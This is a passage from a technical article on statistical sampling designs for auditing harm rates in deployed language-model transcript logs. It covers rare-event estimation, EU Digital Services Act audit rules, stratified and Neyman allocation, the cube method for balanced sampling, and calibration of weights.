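# Balanced and calibrated sampling for auditing the outputs of deployed language models

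## What an audit of deployed outputs estimates

Balanced sampling and calibration weighting are survey methods that make a random sample agree with known facts about the whole population, such as the number of people in each town. Statistical offices developed them for censuses and household surveys. They may also suit audits of deployed language models, because a chatbot's operator logs its traffic and a classifier can sort the whole log into prompt categories such as coding, health and creative writing. The auditor then has an exact count for each category but has not judged the individual exchanges.

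An audit estimates the harm rate, which is the share of all transcripts in a stated period that contain a defined harm. A transcript is one logged exchange between a user and the model. A label is a judgment of whether a transcript contains the harm, made by a person or by a language model called a judge model. Careful labels are expensive. An auditor who has a log of 5 million transcripts and can pay for 3,000 labels will examine six in every ten thousand transcripts, but must still report a rate for all 5 million, with an error margin.

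The rate of a common harm is fairly easy to estimate. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to checking the logs of AI agents on tests, recommends about 200 transcripts for estimating how often violations occur, which is enough to estimate the rate to within 5 percentage points if it is 10% or lower. A margin of 5 points is useless for a harm that occurs in one transcript in a thousand. A simple random sample of n transcripts has a standard error of about √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the harm rate. If p is 0.1% and auditors label 3,000 transcripts, the sample contains three harmful transcripts on average, and about one such sample in twenty contains none. The 95% margin is ±0.11 points, which is larger than the rate itself. Reducing the margin to a quarter of the rate would take about 61,000 labels.

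### Who faces the problem

Real rates are often this low. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put the share of weekly active users showing possible signs of psychosis or mania at around 0.07%, and the share whose conversations include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent at around 0.15%. These figures describe the users' side of the conversation rather than the model's replies, so they are not strictly harm rates, but they are just as hard to measure. Estimates from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million Claude.ai interactions from one week of December 2025, imply that about 0.076% of conversations, or 76,000 in every 100 million, have severe potential to distort a user's sense of reality.

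OpenAI warned that because these events are so rare, a small change in the method of measurement can shift the reported number substantially. It expected its estimates to change as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour changed. Labelling errors are part of the problem. Suppose a judge model catches 90% of harmful transcripts and wrongly flags only 0.5% of harmless ones. At a true harm rate of 0.1%, it will flag 0.59% of the log, nearly six times too many, because harmless transcripts are so numerous. OpenAI compared this to screening for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. An auditor can measure the judge's error rates against human labels and correct for them, but this widens the margin of error. Human labels are also imperfect. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. Sampling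 theory takes the labels as given, so no choice of sampling method can correct a bad label.

Regulators have now given a second group of people this problem, or a similar one. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the added duties, which include assessing and mitigating risks to minors and to users' mental well-being. The designation also requires independent audits at least once a year, but it is not yet settled how much of ChatGPT they will cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the duties apply to the search function, which has 159.1 million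 users in the EU, and that most people use the chatbot in other ways. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI's risk assessment must cover, but the Commission has not ruled on this.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for these audits. Under Article 12, the auditor must choose the sample size and method without interference from the company, and with a view to minimising "detection risk", the risk of missing a misstatement that matters for compliance. The sample must be representative. As appropriate, the auditor must consider the audited period as a whole, changes during it to the service and its context, personalisation, other relevant partitions of the data, and groups such as minors. The audit report must justify both the size and the method. A recital adds that the auditor should, for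 example, sample from the different cohorts that personalisation produces, or identify the margin of error and explain why it is acceptable. Another recital lists chat functions that run on language models among the things an auditor may have to examine. Article 12 does not prescribe a design, a minimum number of items or a maximum error, and it does not mention a harm rate.

That leaves a lot to the auditing firms, whose first reports under the Act suggest that they were checking procedures rather than estimating how common harms are. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) compared the first risk assessments and audits of large platforms. The accounting firm EY typically tested 25 items where a population had more than 250 occurrences, and at least 15 more if it found exceptions. KPMG and Deloitte disclosed less about their samples. Testing 25 items may be a sensible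 way to check whether a company follows a procedure at all. If all 25 pass, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 11%. But a sample of that size would miss a harm present in 0.1% of transcripts more than 97% of the time. The platforms' own measurements come closer to estimating how common harms are. Snapchat samples content at random every day to estimate the share that violates its policies, and YouTube estimates a "violative video rate" from random samples that people review, although Sekwenz and colleagues found that YouTube's sample size and its calculation were not disclosed.

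### The population and the unit

Before drawing a sample, the auditor has to define what counts as a transcript and which transcripts the rate describes. The population is usually every transcript in the log for a stated period. The log may be incomplete, since users delete conversations and operators may withhold some data, and no sample from it can represent the transcripts it omits.

An audit can count turns (one message and its reply), conversations, or users over some window such as a week. The choice changes the rate, sometimes by a large factor. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages showed possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The user rates are higher because one such message in a week is enough to count the user, while that user's ordinary messages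 lower the message rate. A longer window raises the user rate further, even if nobody's behaviour changes. OpenAI's figures on suicide, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, are harder to compare because the message figure also covers implicit indicators and suicidal ideation.

The unit also limits what a labeller can see. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request may look ordinary until one reads it alongside earlier signs of distress, which are sometimes in a separate conversation. A labeller who sees only single turns will pass such a request as harmless. Labelling whole users would catch more of these cases but takes far more reading per label, so the conversation is a reasonable compromise for many harms. The auditor cannot sample one unit and report the rate of another without further work. For example, if every conversation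 has the same small chance of selection, a user with fifty conversations is about fifty times as likely to appear in the sample as a user with one.

### Weights, and why the estimate is unbiased

Once the unit is fixed, the auditor numbers the transcripts from 1 to N. Let y_k be 1 if transcript k contains the harm and 0 if it does not, so the harm rate p is the average of the y_k. The auditor decides in advance the chance that each transcript enters the sample, called its inclusion probability π_k, which can differ between transcripts. The design weight, 1/π_k, is the number of transcripts that a sampled one represents, so a transcript with a 1 in 250 chance of selection represents 250.

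The standard estimator adds up the design weights of the harmful transcripts in the sample S and divides by N:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k \in S}\frac{y_k}{\pi_k}$$

Statisticians know it as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after a paper of 1952. Tillé and Wilhelm (2016), in *Probability Sampling Designs*, add the name of Narain, who published it a year earlier. To see that it is unbiased, let I_k be 1 if transcript k enters the sample and 0 otherwise. The average value of I_k over all possible samples is π_k, and so

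$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{y_k I_k}{\pi_k}, \qquad E(\hat p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{y_k\,\pi_k}{\pi_k} = p.$$

The proof's only requirement of the design is that every π_k is greater than zero, so the sample does not have to look like the log. Tillé and Wilhelm call the idea of "representativity" misleading because it suggests that a sample should be a scale copy of the population, when it is often better to take more of the units about which the statistician is most uncertain. Article 12 of the EU's audit rules uses nearly the same word, so an auditor who samples unequally would do well to explain in the report that the weights, not the make-up of the sample, make the estimate valid for the whole log.

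Suppose that 250,000 of the 5 million transcripts in the earlier example fall in a sensitive category such as mental health. The auditor draws 1,000 of these (design weight 250) and 2,000 of the remaining 4.75 million (design weight 2,375). Sixteen of the sampled sensitive transcripts and one of the others are harmful. The raw share of harmful transcripts in the sample is 17 in 3,000, or 0.57%, which is far too high because the auditor oversampled the category where harm was likely. The weighted estimate is (16 × 250 + 1 × 2,375) / 5,000,000, or 0.13%. Without the one harmful transcript outside the sensitive category, it would have been 0.08%. The weighted estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over all the samples the auditor might have drawn equals the true rate, but the estimate from any one sample can be some way off.

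### Dividing the labels among categories

The design in that example is a stratified sample. The auditor splits the log into non-overlapping groups, or strata (here the prompt categories), and draws a separate simple random sample from each. One reason to stratify is that a simple random sample of the whole log would use a large share of the labels on coding help. *Who's in Charge?* found that software development made up about 40% of interactions and carried minimal risk of the harms it studied, while the high-risk domains together made up a smaller share.

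Write N_h for the number of transcripts in category h, W_h = N_h/N for its share of the traffic, n_h for the labels spent there, and p̂_h for the share of those labels that are positive. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator becomes a weighted average of the category rates. Its variance, when the sample is a tiny part of the log, is a sum over categories:

$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat p) \approx \sum_h \frac{W_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h}, \qquad S_h^2 \approx p_h(1-p_h)$$

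Here S_h is the standard deviation of the labels within category h. Differences in harm rate between categories no longer add to the variance, because the auditor uses the exact category sizes rather than the random proportions in a sample.

It remains to choose the n_h. Proportional allocation gives each category its share of the traffic:

$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_h}{N}$$

Every transcript then has the same inclusion probability, n/N. Compared with a simple random sample, the variance falls by Σ W_h (p_h − p)² / n, the spread of the category rates around the overall rate. Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that the variance is smallest, for a given total of labels, if each category receives labels in proportion to its size times its standard deviation:

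$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_h S_h}{\sum_{\ell} N_\ell S_\ell}$$

For rare harms these two rules give very different results. Suppose the true harm rate is 1.6% in the sensitive category and 0.02% elsewhere, which makes 0.099% overall. With 3,000 labels:

| Design | Labels in the sensitive category | Labels elsewhere | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 150 | about 2,850 | 0.057 | ±0.113 |
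| Proportional allocation | 150 | 2,850 | 0.057 | ±0.112 |
| Neyman allocation | 955 | 2,045 | 0.036 | ±0.071 |

Proportional allocation reduces the variance by barely 1%, even though one category is eighty times as harmful as the other. Almost all the uncertainty about a rare yes-or-no event is about which transcripts within each category are harmful, and fixing the category sizes doesn't reduce it. Neyman allocation cuts the variance by 61%, which a simple random sample would need about 7,600 labels to match. Even so, the margin is about 70% of the rate.

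Neyman's rule uses the standard deviations, which depend on the harm rates the audit is supposed to find. The auditor therefore has to guess them from an earlier audit or from a risk score, which is a model's prediction, made for every transcript, of how likely harm is. A wrong guess makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, unless the auditor guesses that a category contains no harm. The rule then gives that category no labels, so its transcripts have an inclusion probability of zero and any harm in them is left out of the estimate. Setting a small minimum number of labels per category prevents this.

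The margin of error has a similar weakness. If a sample of 2,000 labeled outputs from outside the sensitive category contains no harmful ones, the usual formula treats all outputs outside that category as adding nothing to the variance, although a harm rate of up to about 0.15% among them would be consistent with the result. In the example, that alone could add 0.14 percentage points to an overall rate of about 0.1%.

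### This period's rate and the next one's

All of this concerns the log from which the auditor drew the sample. People who read an audit usually want to know about the months that follow it. The harm rate in any period t is

$$p_t = \sum_h W_{h,t}\;p_{h,t}$$

and it can move in two ways. Users may ask for different things, which changes the shares W (a mix shift), or the harm rate inside a category may change. The second kind of change can be large and sudden. OpenAI estimated that a single update to GPT-5 reduced responses that fell short of its standards in challenging mental-health conversations by 65%. A perfect measurement from before the update would have overstated the later rate in those conversations almost threefold. The EU rules tell auditors to consider changes during the audited period, which is a reason to spread the sample across it, but even a well-spread sample contains no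 transcripts from the following year.

Stratifying by prompt category already makes the sample match one set of known totals, because the design weights in each category add up to exactly N_h. An auditor usually knows other totals as well, such as the traffic by language, the length of conversations or the sum of the risk scores, but crossing them all into strata soon leaves cells too small to sample. Balanced sampling matches many such totals at once when the auditor draws the sample, and calibration adjusts the weights afterwards to match them. No published audit is known to have drawn a deployed model's transcripts by balanced sampling, so the evidence has to come from related uses and calculation. The main questions are whether matching known totals makes the harm-rate estimate more precise than a well-allocated stratified sample already does, and whether the estimate still holds when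 the mix of prompts changes.

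## The French census: random samples that match known totals

In 1926 the Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had to decide which family records of the 1921 census to keep. The statistical office needed space for a new census and was going to destroy all but a sample of about 15%. Gini and Galvani wanted the sample to represent the whole country in its main demographic, social, economic and geographic features. They calculated that 29 of Italy's 214 districts, drawn at random, had only about an 8% chance of coming close to the national mean income. So they picked 29 districts by hand whose averages on seven control variables, including the birth rate, were close to the national averages.

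The averages of the seven controls agreed well, but *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (Neyman, 1934) reports that the averages of other characteristics often agreed poorly. Full distributions agreed worse still, even for the seven controls.

Neyman objected that matching the average of a control helps only if the quantity of interest is linearly related to it. He plotted mean income against the birth rate for the Italian districts, and the relationship was far from linear. He also built an artificial population of 18 people to show the resulting error. A third of them live in districts where the control is −1, a third where it is 0 and a third where it is +1. A sample of one person from the low group, five from the middle and one from the high group has an average control of 0, as in the population. If the quantity of interest averages −9, 0 and +9 in the three groups,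 such samples give the right answer on average. If the middle group's average is 9 instead of 0, the true mean is 3 but such samples give 6.4 on average, because five-sevenths of each sample comes from a group that makes up a third of the population.

Nobody can tell how large such an error might be in a hand-picked sample, because checking the straight-line assumption would require the survey that the sample was meant to replace. Neyman also thought 29 huge districts were far too few. He compared the method to staking £100 on a single bet instead of spreading it over a hundred bets. He suggested treating the 214 districts as strata and sampling the communes inside each.

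Neyman's criticism put many statisticians off balanced samples, although it applies only to picking the units by hand. *Corrado Gini, a pioneer in balanced sampling and inequality theory* (Langel and Tillé, 2011) credits the British statistician Frank Yates with pointing out that a sample can be both balanced and random, and that it is satisfactory only if it is random. Yates suggested drawing a random sample, then drawing more units one at a time and swapping in each one that improved the balance.

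Swapping and the related method of drawing whole samples until one happens to balance change the inclusion probabilities. Tillé (2011), in *Ten years of balanced sampling with the cube method*, explains that units close to the population average enter the sample more often than planned and units far from it less often. In an audit, the units far from the average would include very long transcripts and those with high risk scores, which an auditor least wants to lose. This may matter less in practice. Tillé cites work by Wayne Fuller showing that the original weights still give efficient estimates after such rejections, and simulations in which the rejection method did as well as the cube method. But the cube method keeps the inclusion probabilities exact, so the unbiasedness proof for the weighted estimator applies to it unchanged.

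### The balancing equation

Suppose the auditor knows m facts about every transcript, such as its category, language and length, and writes them as a list of numbers **x**_k. A sample S is balanced if

$$\sum_{k\in S}\frac{\mathbf x_k}{\pi_k}=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf x_k$$

The left side is the design-weighted estimate of each total, and the right side is the total itself. If one of the variables is 1 for coding transcripts and 0 for all others, the sample estimates the number of coding transcripts without error. A variable that is 1 for every transcript makes the weights add up to N. If the variable is π_k, the left side is the number of transcripts in the sample, so the equation fixes the sample size.

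Stratified sampling is therefore a special case, with one indicator variable for each category. The general equation also allows groups that overlap. An auditor can match the traffic in 20 categories and in 15 languages with about 35 variables, instead of drawing a separate sample from each of the 300 combinations. The auditor can also include numerical variables such as length.

Balancing makes estimates more precise by removing the variation that the balancing variables predict. *Balanced Sampling*, a methods note by Costa and Merly-Alpa from the French statistical office, shows this by splitting each label into a predicted part and a remainder, y_k = **x**_k·β + e_k. In the weighted estimator, the predicted parts add up to β times the known totals for every balanced sample, so only the remainders make the estimate vary from one sample to the next.

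The estimate is unbiased even if the straight-line relation that Gini and Galvani needed does not hold. The relation only affects how much the auditor gains from balancing. Tillé notes that the estimator also remains unbiased when the balancing variables contain errors, provided that the totals come from the same faulty records. A classifier that labels some health questions as "other" therefore makes the balancing a little less useful but does not bias the estimated harm rate.

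### How the census uses it

France replaced its traditional census with a rolling one in 2004. According to UNECE (2006), the UN's economic commission for Europe, the country had 35,750 municipalities with fewer than 10,000 people, and half the population lived in them. Insee, the French statistical office, divided these municipalities into five groups and surveys every household in one group each year. In larger towns it divides the addresses instead, and each year it surveys a sample of addresses from one group. A street usually has addresses from several groups. Insee puts the yearly sample at about 8% of a town's dwellings, or about 40% over the five-year cycle.

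In *La repondération des enquêtes annuelles de recensement*, Pendoli, Hallépée and Sautory describe how the office formed the groups. Within each region, it drew small municipalities, each with the same one-in-five chance of selection, and balanced them on housing and socio-demographic variables from the 1999 census, including the population of each *département* (a French county). It did the same with the addresses in each large town, but without the county populations. Equal probabilities make it easy to form several groups because the units left over after a balanced draw are also balanced, so each later group can come from the units that remain.

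Chauvet and Tillé (2007), in *Application of Fast SAS Macros for Balancing Samples*, demonstrated balanced sampling on an artificial town of 26,471 addresses. They balanced on 18 variables: households, households in shared buildings, men and women in five age bands each, working and non-working people, and four nationality groups. Estimates from a one-in-five sample of 5,294 addresses matched all 18 totals to within 0.06%. For instance, the estimated number of foreigners from outside the EU was 8,985, and the true number was 8,990. The largest error rose to 0.41% for a sample of 1,500 addresses and 1.74% across three samples of 500. These smaller samples were drawn with probabilities proportional to the number of households at each address.

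These figures show only that the algorithm works as designed, since they concern the variables it was set to match. The evidence on other variables is more mixed. Deville and Tillé (2004) set out the cube method in full in *Efficient balanced sampling*. They reported that balancing had cut variances by 20 to 90% compared with simple random sampling in several projects at the statistical office, but gave no separate figure for the census. In their simulation, they drew 20 of 50 clusters of Swedish municipalities and balanced the sample on four variables. The mean squared error for eight other variables fell by 9 to 85%.

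The real census groups were also less well balanced than those in the artificial town. Pendoli and colleagues used single groups to estimate county populations on the 1999 census date. Perfectly balanced groups would have reproduced the populations exactly, but most of the estimates were off by more than 4%. Small municipalities caused more than 80% of the imbalance in nine out of ten counties, because a group may contain only a few of them in any one county. As a result, population estimates from the yearly surveys fluctuated from year to year, and the office later corrected the weights with tax data. Before the correction, a quarter of counties had a yearly estimate more than 2% away from the full census figure. Afterwards, 9% did.

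Percentages were affected much less than totals. In 95% of counties, the yearly survey's estimate of the share of workers in part-time jobs was within 0.9 percentage points of the census figure, with both the old and the new weights. A harm rate is also a percentage, and the auditor knows exactly how many transcripts there are. This suggests that imperfect balance would affect an audit less than it affected the French population counts, but also that some of the large gains for totals would not carry over to audits.

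The electricity company EDF provides the closest parallel to chat logs among the other uses Tillé lists. Its new meters recorded household consumption continuously and produced more data than the company could archive, so a researcher used balanced sampling to choose which households' records to keep.

### The cube method step by step

The cube method is named for the cube whose corners represent the possible samples. With three transcripts, each sample is a list of three zeros and ones, which are the coordinates of a corner. The sample that contains the first and third transcripts is the corner (1, 0, 1). The inclusion probabilities, say (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), are a point inside the cube. With N transcripts, the cube has N dimensions and 2^N corners.

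The balancing equation cuts a flat slice through this cube. The slice contains the point **π**, since putting each π_k in place of the zero or one satisfies the equation, and a balanced sample is a corner that lies in the slice. The algorithm starts at **π** and walks at random inside the slice until it can go no further. Deville and Tillé call this the flight phase. Each step works as follows:

1. Choose a direction **u** that stays inside the slice, which means that Σ u_k **x**_k/π_k = 0. Set u_k to zero for every transcript whose fate is already settled.
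2. Find the largest distance λ₁ that one can go forwards, and the largest distance λ₂ backwards, before some coordinate reaches 0 or 1.
3. Choose between the two end points at random, with these probabilities:

$$\Pr(\text{forwards, by }\lambda_1\mathbf u)=\frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2},\qquad \Pr(\text{backwards, by }\lambda_2\mathbf u)=\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}$$

The longer move gets the smaller probability, so the average move is (λ₁λ₂ − λ₂λ₁)/(λ₁ + λ₂) times **u**, which is zero. The average position therefore stays at the starting point, and each transcript ends up in the sample with exactly the probability π_k that the auditor chose. Each step also sets at least one coordinate to 0 or 1, where it stays, so the walk takes at most N steps.

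Chauvet and Tillé work through a case with five units. The sample must have two units, and a second balancing variable requires exactly one of them to be unit 1, 2 or 5. One run goes like this:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Chance of this move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | |
| After step 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| After step 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
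| After step 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The first step changes units 1 and 2 by equal amounts in opposite directions. It can raise unit 1 by 0.3, which brings unit 2 to zero, or lower unit 1 by 0.2, which brings unit 1 to zero. The probability of raising unit 1 is therefore 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4. Unit 1 goes to 0.5 with probability 0.4 and otherwise to 0, so its average stays at the original 0.2. The run ends with units 3 and 5 in the sample.

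This walk ended at a corner, but some walks stop before reaching one. The flight phase ends when no direction satisfies all m balancing conditions. While more than m transcripts are undecided, there are more unknowns than equations, so such a direction always exists. At most m transcripts therefore remain undecided at the end, however large the log.

A second phase, the landing phase, decides which of the remaining units to include. It is necessary because a perfectly balanced sample may not exist. Tillé gives the example of drawing two units with equal probability from four whose values are 0, 1, 2 and 4. For the sample to be balanced, the two values would have to add up to 3.5, which is impossible because they are whole numbers.

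The landing phase can use linear programming. The program lists every way of including or excluding the undecided transcripts and scores each combination by how far it upsets the balance. It then assigns probabilities to the combinations to minimize the expected score while preserving each transcript's own probability. Each additional undecided transcript doubles the number of combinations, and 19 transcripts give about 500,000. With more than about 20 balancing variables, Tillé recommends dropping the least important one, continuing the walk without it, and repeating this until every transcript is decided. The variables dropped first end up the worst balanced, so the order matters. Both methods preserve the inclusion probabilities exactly and the balance approximately.

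### Four transcripts

A small log contains four transcripts. Transcript 1 is a coding request in English, 2 is a coding request in French, 3 is a health question in English and 4 is a health question in French. Each has an inclusion probability of 1/2, and the auditor balances on category and language. The sample must then contain one coding and one health transcript, with one in English and one in French.

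The only direction that satisfies all these conditions is (1, −1, −1, 1) or its reverse. From the starting point (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2), we can move 1/2 either way, so a single step completes the sample. It ends at (1, 0, 0, 1), which is the sample {1, 4}, or at (0, 1, 1, 0), which is {2, 3}, each with probability 1/2.

Each sampled transcript has a design weight of 2, so both samples estimate two transcripts in each category and two in each language, which is correct. Neither gets the combinations right. The sample {1, 4} implies that the log contains two English coding transcripts and no French ones, when it has one of each. How much this matters depends on where the harm is:

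| Harmful transcripts | Estimated number from {1, 4} | Estimated number from {2, 3} | Variance, balanced | Variance, simple random sample of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 (all health) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 2 and 4 (all French) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 4 only (French health) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1.33 |

If the harm follows category or language, balancing removes the error completely. If it occurs only in French health questions, balancing on the two margins does not help. This case is realistic, since a model could easily have a weakness in only one subject and one language. In the last row, balancing triples the variance. Averaged over all six ways of placing two harmful transcripts in the log, the balanced design has a variance of 1.33, the same as simple random sampling. Balancing improves on simple random sampling only to the extent that the auditor's chosen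 variables are related to the harm.

The usual method of estimating a variance also fails in this example. The exact variance of the weighted estimate depends on the joint inclusion probability of each pair, the chance that both transcripts enter the sample. The standard unbiased estimator divides the contribution of each sampled pair by this probability. But transcripts 1 and 2 can never appear together, and neither can 1 and 3, 2 and 4, or 3 and 4. Four of the six pairs therefore have a joint probability of zero, and no sample can contain any information about them. In the last row of the table, one sample contains only harmful transcripts and the other only harmless ones, so neither shows any variation even though each estimate is wrong by two.

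A log of millions of transcripts has many in most combinations, so impossible pairs should be much rarer. Deville and Tillé simulated the joint probabilities for several populations and found them all above zero except in very special cases, but they had no practical way to calculate them in general. The probabilities can also be unstable. In one of their examples, changing two of the balancing values in the sixth decimal place takes a pair's joint probability from 0.25 to 0.

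### A margin of error from the residuals

Deville and Tillé's solution avoids the pairs altogether. They treat a balanced sample as if someone had included or excluded each unit independently and kept only the results that happened to balance. Fixing the totals of the balancing variables then removes whatever variation those variables explain, and what remains is the variation of the residuals. Rubin and Chauvet (2024), in *Construction d'un échantillonnage équilibré avec remise*, give the approximation in this form, for the estimated number Ŷ of harmful transcripts:

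$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat Y)\approx\frac{N}{N-m}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1-\pi_k}{\pi_k}\,E_k^2,\qquad E_k=y_k-\mathbf x_k^{\top}\mathbf B$$

Here **B** is the set of coefficients from a regression of the labels on the balancing variables, with each transcript weighted by (1 − π_k)/π_k. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the harm rate. The formula uses only the inclusion probabilities that the auditor fixed in advance. In the four-transcript log, m is 3 because three of the four margins are independent, and the formula gives the exact variances of 0, 0, 1 and 4 for the four rows of the table.

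That calculation needs all the labels. An auditor has only the sample, and replaces the sum over the log with a weighted sum over the sampled transcripts. A simple version of the estimator in Tillé's review is

$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\hat Y)=\frac{n}{n-m}\sum_{k\in S}\frac{1-\pi_k}{\pi_k^2}\,\bigl(y_k-\mathbf x_k^{\top}\hat{\mathbf b}\bigr)^2$$

where the coefficients now come from a regression within the sample. The sample must be larger than the number of balancing variables, so the formula cannot rescue an auditor who has labelled two transcripts and balanced on three margins. With 3,000 labels and 20 variables, the factor n/(n − m) is only 1.007.

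When all inclusion probabilities are equal and the sample is a small part of the log, the variance of the estimated harm rate is about (1 − R²) times that of a simple random sample, where R² is the share of the variation in the labels that the balancing variables explain. In a simulation that shows this pattern, Rubin and Chauvet built artificial populations of 1,000 units whose outcome depended on one balancing variable plus some noise, and drew 1,000 samples of 100 from each.

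| R² | Variance, simple random sample | Variance, cube method | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.997 | 32,900 | 519 | 99 |
| 0.787 | 39,300 | 10,200 | 9,660 |
| 0.117 | 272,000 | 235,000 | 237,000 |
| 0.036 | 855,000 | 844,000 | 927,000 |

Balancing removes 98% of the variance in the top row and about 1% in the bottom one. Rare harms belong near the bottom because even good predictors of them have a low R². In the earlier example with one sensitive category, knowing the category gives an R² of only 0.012, so balancing on the categories with equal probabilities would gain as little as proportional allocation did. Even if a very good risk score flagged 1% of the traffic, all the harm fell in that group, and one in ten of its transcripts were harmful, R² would be only about 0.1, because the other nine in ten would be harmless.

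An auditor of rare harms can therefore gain more from choosing good inclusion probabilities than from balance alone. The cube method allows the auditor to do both. Tillé explains that each unit's probability should ideally be proportional to the expected size of its regression error, which extends Neyman's allocation from strata to individual units. The balancing variables can be anything known for the whole log, including a model's uncertainty about each transcript.

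The formula assumes exact balance, so it ignores the landing phase. In the top row of the table, where the balancing variables explain nearly everything, the small error from landing is most of what remains, and the true variance is about five times the formula's value. In the other three rows the formula is within about 10% of the simulated variance, so this should be a minor worry for harm rates. Costa and Merly-Alpa add that the draw must be as random as the balancing allows. A file sorted by date or user breaks this condition because the order acts as a hidden stratification, but shuffling the log before drawing is an easy fix. Shuffling doesn't fix a weakness the formula shares with the stratified one, which is that both estimate zero variance when the sample contains no harmful transcripts.

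### Rounding, large logs and many strata

Because the landing phase has at most m transcripts to settle, the error in any balanced total is at most m times the largest value of |x_k/π_k|, as Deville and Tillé prove. For an audit with 20 yes-or-no variables and 3,000 transcripts drawn with equal probability, the sample's share of any category is off by at most 20/3,000, or 0.67 percentage points, and usually by much less. A simple random sample of the same size would have a 95% margin of error of ±1.8 points for a category with half the traffic. As the sample size n grows, the error from balancing shrinks in proportion to m/n, while the error of a simple random sample shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

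The first few variables have almost no drawback, but adding more loosens the balance. Tillé warns that precision also stops improving while the variance estimate becomes less stable. He recommends a short list of variables that are closely related to the outcome and not too closely related to one another.

Costa and Merly-Alpa point out that people who don't respond to a household survey upset the balance of its sample, however carefully it was drawn. Chat logs mostly avoid this problem because the transcripts are already collected, although a labeller may find some impossible to judge. Deville and Tillé named quality control as one of the uses particularly suited to balanced sampling, because it has no non-response. But balanced sampling requires the balancing variables for every transcript, whereas calibration needs only their totals.

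The size of the log was once a serious obstacle. In the original algorithm, the number of operations grew with up to the square of the population size, and the first program could handle 50,000 units with 30 variables. A hundred times as many transcripts could have taken ten thousand times as long. But any m + 1 undecided transcripts are enough to guarantee a direction for the next step of the walk, so the algorithm can work on a small block, replace each transcript once it is selected or rejected, and go through the file once. *A fast algorithm of balanced sampling* (Chauvet and Tillé, 2006) used a fast implementation to make the running time grow only in proportion to the population, and reported that it could handle several hundred thousand units. By 2011 Tillé gave the running time as proportional to N × m² and considered populations of several million feasible. That covers the 5 million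 transcripts in the example, though doubling the number of balancing variables would still quadruple the running time. *Techniques avancées d'échantillonnage* (Chauvet, 2024), a course for French official statisticians, teaches balanced sampling with two free R packages, one for drawing samples and the other for estimating variances.

Even with a fast algorithm, it is hard to balance a sample inside many groups at once. An auditor might want the right mix of languages and lengths within each prompt category, not just across the whole log. Chauvet and Tillé faced the same problem when they divided their artificial town into 36 zones. Balancing on all 18 variables in every zone, as well as fixing the sample sizes, would have needed 612 balancing variables. The draw would have been much slower, and the zones whose variables the landing phase dropped first would have been very badly balanced.

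They instead ran a separate flight phase in each zone, which left a few addresses undecided in each. They pooled these addresses, ran a flight phase on them to balance the town as a whole, and ran the landing phase only once, at the end. The resulting sample of 5,296 addresses had the intended number in every zone, give or take one, and matched the town's totals to within 0.11%. The match within zones was rougher, with an average error over the 18 variables of 0.4% to 1.4%, depending on the zone, and a worst single error of 6.8%.

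With hundreds of strata, the pooled leftovers become a large problem. Rubin and Chauvet point to a later algorithm for highly stratified populations, which Caren Hasler and Tillé published in 2014. In such populations, a sample may take only a few units from each stratum. This version would suit an auditor who crosses prompt categories with languages and wants some control over every combination, including French health questions.

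## Deville and Särndal's proposal: adjusting weights after the sample is drawn

An auditor who already has a sample can no longer balance it, but can still change its weights. Suppose the auditor drew 2,000 transcripts at random from a log of 1,000,000, so each has a design weight of 500. The log contains 50,000 transcripts about mental health. The sample should contain about 100 of them but contains 90, so the estimated size of the category is 45,000 (90 times 500). If the auditor raises the weight of each from 500 to 555.6 (50,000 divided by 90), the estimate becomes exact. The other 1,910 transcripts represent slightly too many, so their weights fall from 500 to 497.4.

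Suppose nine of the 90 transcripts and two of the 1,910 are harmful. The design weights give 11 × 500 = 5,500 harmful transcripts, or 0.55% of the log. The new weights give 9 × 555.6 + 2 × 497.4 = 5,995, or 0.60%. The estimate rises because the sample underrepresented the category with the higher rate of harmful transcripts. The correction is small compared with the standard error, which is about 0.17 percentage points.

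This adjustment is called post-stratification, and it was already common practice when Deville and Särndal (1990) extended it to any set of known totals in *Calibration Estimators and Generalized Raking Techniques in Survey Sampling*. Their method, which they called calibration, keeps the sample and changes its weights as little as possible so that the weighted totals equal the known ones. They published the theory in a journal in 1992, and Deville later devised the cube method with Tillé.

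### The smallest change that reproduces the totals

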